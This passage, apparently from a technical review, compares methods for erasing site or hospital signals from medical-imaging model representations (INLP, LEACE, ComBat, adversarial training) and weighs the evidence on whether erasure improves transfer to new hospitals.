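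The method needs a batch of images from any new hospital to estimate that hospital's shift and spread, whereas INLP and LEACE produce one fixed map that works on a single image from anywhere. It also does not correct for how the numbers vary together. If two numbers rise together at hospital A and move in opposite directions at B, a nonlinear classifier can still tell the hospitals apart. Rahbar cites a 2022 study in which site remained predictable after researchers adjusted means and spreads.

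### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the network, or a small trainable layer after it, so that a site classifier fails. The site classifier tries to minimise its loss L_site, while the layer before it tries to increase that loss and keep the disease loss low:

min (layer, disease classifier) max (site classifier) L_disease − λ L_site

A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the site gradient during backpropagation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *AdvDINO* (Su, Harary and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique in pretraining to reduce differences between slides in lung cancer images.

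If the site classifier used in training can no longer predict site, that is weak evidence that the site signal has been removed. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier work on text in which an attribute seemed hidden, but new classifiers with the same architecture could often still recover it. The team therefore needs to freeze the finished representation and train a new site probe on it.

| Method | Guarantee | What may remain |
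|---|---|---|
| INLP | The removed probes no longer work; new linear probes fail only after enough rounds | Nonlinear site information |
| LEACE | No linear probe beats a constant output on the data used for fitting | Nonlinear site information, and linear information within one diagnosis |
| ComBat | Each number has roughly the same mean and spread at every site, apart from the attributes kept | Differences in how the numbers vary together |
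| Adversarial training | None | Anything that a fresh classifier can find |

### What nonlinear classifiers recover

Linear erasure can leave substantial information behind. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying a word's gender association from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

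Askari and Golnari (2026) found an even larger gap in chest X-rays in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from the representations of RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest radiographs. The AUROC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683 with a linear probe, but only to 0.994 with a small neural network. The linear probe may have stayed above chance because they fitted LEACE on single images but ran the probe on averages of each patient's images.

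LEACE's guarantee also weakens on new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, using four image models. Linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. On new people, linear probes averaged 0.54–0.55 and small neural networks averaged 0.86–0.90.

These experiments erased personal attributes rather than site. Before removal, a small neural network usually predicts site in brain scans no better than a linear probe does, but this is weak evidence of what the network could recover afterwards. The team should run both probes again after removal.

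### When site and disease go together

Erasing site from lopsided data can damage disease predictions even when the two signals lie on separate axes. In the toy example with the original mix of 900 and 100, the hospitals' averages differ by 10 on the stain axis and, because most tumour patches come from A, by 1.6 on the cell axis. LEACE equalises both, and the only reading left is the cell value minus 0.16 times the stain value:

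| | Tumour | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Hospital B | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The two common groups, A's tumour patches and B's normal ones, are now only 0.4 apart, with a scatter of about 0.3. A tumour probe's accuracy on the same mix of patches drops from nearly 100% to 77%. Tumour and normal tissue are still 2 apart within each hospital, but the threshold that separates them now differs between hospitals. Site is also still easy to predict within one tissue type, because A's tumour patches centre on 0.2 and B's on 1.8.

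He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable when site and disease are associated. If erasure equalises the site averages but leaves any difference between the disease averages, a linear probe can still detect site within at least one disease group.

The medical example used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was pneumothorax, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear pneumothorax probe on RAD-DINO's vectors fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUROC of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the disease information remained in a form that the linear probe couldn't use.

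Erasing the average difference within each diagnosis recovered most of the loss, with a linear AUROC of 0.865, and hid the tube about as well among patients with the same diagnosis. In the toy example, this method removes only the stain axis and leaves the tumour probe intact. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested a similar refinement for INLP, training each round's probe on examples from a single class. Fitting the eraser on balanced data serves the same purpose but needs enough images of every combination. In the X-ray study, only about 100 images per fit showed a tube without a pneumothorax, so the correction for that group was imprecise.

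### Removing site from brain scans

Rahbar's experiments show that how much removing the site signal hurts performance depends on the task. INLP lowered the site score at the deepest layer from 0.94 to 0.066, and ComBat lowered it to 0. Rahbar then trained classifiers on all sites but one and tested them on the remaining site. For sex, balanced accuracy was 58.0% without removal, 62.6% with INLP and 61.6% with ComBat. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the representation held little information about sex even before removal.

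For autism diagnosis, which was more closely tied to site, ComBat did better than INLP because it preserved differences associated with the diagnosis. Anyone using this approach has to keep the test patients' diagnoses out of the adjustment, since they would leak the answer into the test.

Removing the site signal harmed segmentation, the task of outlining brain structures, much more. Rahbar trained a decoder on the frozen network's features and measured its Dice score at held-out sites. Dice measures the overlap between predicted and reference outlines, and 1 is perfect.

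| What Rahbar removed | Dice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 |
| Site directions at the deepest of five stages | 0.84 |
| Site directions at all five stages | 0.18 |
| The same number of random directions | 0.83 |

Dice scores fell most for deep structures, from 0.832 to 0.004 for the hippocampus and from 0.923 to 0.155 for the brainstem. For cerebral white matter, they fell from 0.892 to 0.788. Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode site information also encode anatomy.

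The random-direction control rules out the number of removed directions as the cause, but it probably doesn't match the variance removed. Site directions tend to have high variance, and a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions usually has much less. The decoder had also learned with all the directions present, so removing any high-variance ones might have disrupted it. A better control would remove unrelated directions with the same total variance, and retraining the decoder would show whether the anatomical information was gone.

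Removing the site signal was also unlikely to improve segmentation much, because a decoder trained on just two sites already scored 0.84 at the others. The reference outlines may inflate that score, since they came from a tool designed to be robust to scanner differences.

### Does lower site accuracy improve transfer?

So far, the evidence doesn't show that making site harder to predict reliably improves disease prediction at new hospitals. In the most direct test, *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer* (April 2026), Bouaziz and Chebouba pretrained a small network without disease labels on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. One version included an adversarial site classifier. They then froze each network, trained a linear pneumonia classifier on NIH images, and tested it on images from a Radiological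 Society of North America (RSNA) challenge.

| Pretraining | Site probe accuracy (chance 50%) | Pneumonia AUROC on RSNA |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adversary | 98.9% | 0.780 ± 0.020 |
| With the adversary | 85.0% | 0.724 ± 0.096 |

The figures are means and standard deviations over three random seeds. The adversary made site harder to predict, but AUROC fell on average and varied much more between seeds. Three seeds are too few to establish that the adversary did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit, even though the researchers chose its strength partly by its performance on target data.

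Pretraining on the two X-ray collections helped far more, raising the RSNA score from 0.674 (for a network pretrained on everyday photographs) to 0.780. Site remained almost perfectly predictable, so transfer can improve a lot without any real reduction in the site signal.

On CheXpert, the version with the adversary scored 0.800, compared with 0.731 without it, but that test set contained only eight pneumonia cases. The RSNA result is also weaker evidence about performance at new hospitals than it seems, because the challenge drew its images from the NIH collection, so the test images differ from the training images more in labelling and selection than in hospital or scanner.

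In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) trained a small adversarial layer on top of each of 11 frozen models. The task was to distinguish two types of tumour in 4,029 breast cancer patches from four TCGA hospitals.

| Model | Hospital AUROC, before → after | Disease AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.96 → 0.51 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Virchow | 0.91 → 0.49 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
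| UNI | 0.95 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.99 → 0.76 | 0.95 → 0.94 |

Disease performance barely changed, but Zhang had kept only easy patches, those that another pathology model, CONCH, classified correctly with over 80% confidence. Zhang also doesn't describe training a new hospital classifier on the adapted vectors, so the low hospital scores may partly reflect training the vectors to defeat the adversarial classifier, rather than a loss of hospital information.

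The cross-validation kept each slide's patches together but didn't hold out whole hospitals, so this experiment can't show whether the features transfer better to new hospitals. A later paper, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026), reports that disease performance held steady or improved, particularly on data from outside the training domain. Nguyen and Ho (2026), in *fmMAP*, report lower site accuracy and higher tissue-type accuracy after transforming the features of eight pathology models. The better tissue classification is encouraging, but showing better transfer would require testing at held-out hospitals.

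Even a perfect eraser fitted on hospitals A and B removes only what separates A from B. If a new hospital C cuts its tissue sections thicker than either of them, that difference stays in the representation.

### Interpreting the change in output

A classifier may still rely on site even if its predictions don't change when site directions are removed, because the same information may be available elsewhere. In Rahbar's segmentation results, removing site directions from the deepest stage alone had no effect, but the decoder also received features from the four earlier stages through connections that bypass the deepest one. A nonlinear classifier may also keep using site information that linear erasure doesn't remove.

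Even if removal is incomplete, a change in predictions can still show that a classifier relied on the removed information. In Askari and Golnari's study, a neural network could still read sex almost perfectly after erasure, and disease AUROC fell by only 0.01–0.02. But erasure narrowed an age gap in how often the classifiers called sick patients healthy. The gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054 with one model and from 0.136 to 0.101 with RAD-DINO. This suggests that the original classifiers had been using linear information about age, sex or race. The researchers erased all three together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

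When predictions get worse, the team has to separate the effect of losing site information from other damage. Amnesic probing does this by removing the same number of random directions and comparing the results. Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with both INLP and LEACE and reached different conclusions depending on the method. INLP removed 360 directions in 20 rounds and had its greatest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its greatest effect at layer 11. Their random control removed 18 directions, which is a fair comparison for LEACE but far too few for INLP.

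They then erased part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, another language model. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older linear method that doesn't account for correlations between features. Random removal left it at 0.69. Both erasers raised the error far more than random removal did, but the older one made the model's reliance on part of speech look about two and a half times as large. A drop in disease accuracy after removing site could be inflated in the same way, so a second eraser would be a useful check.
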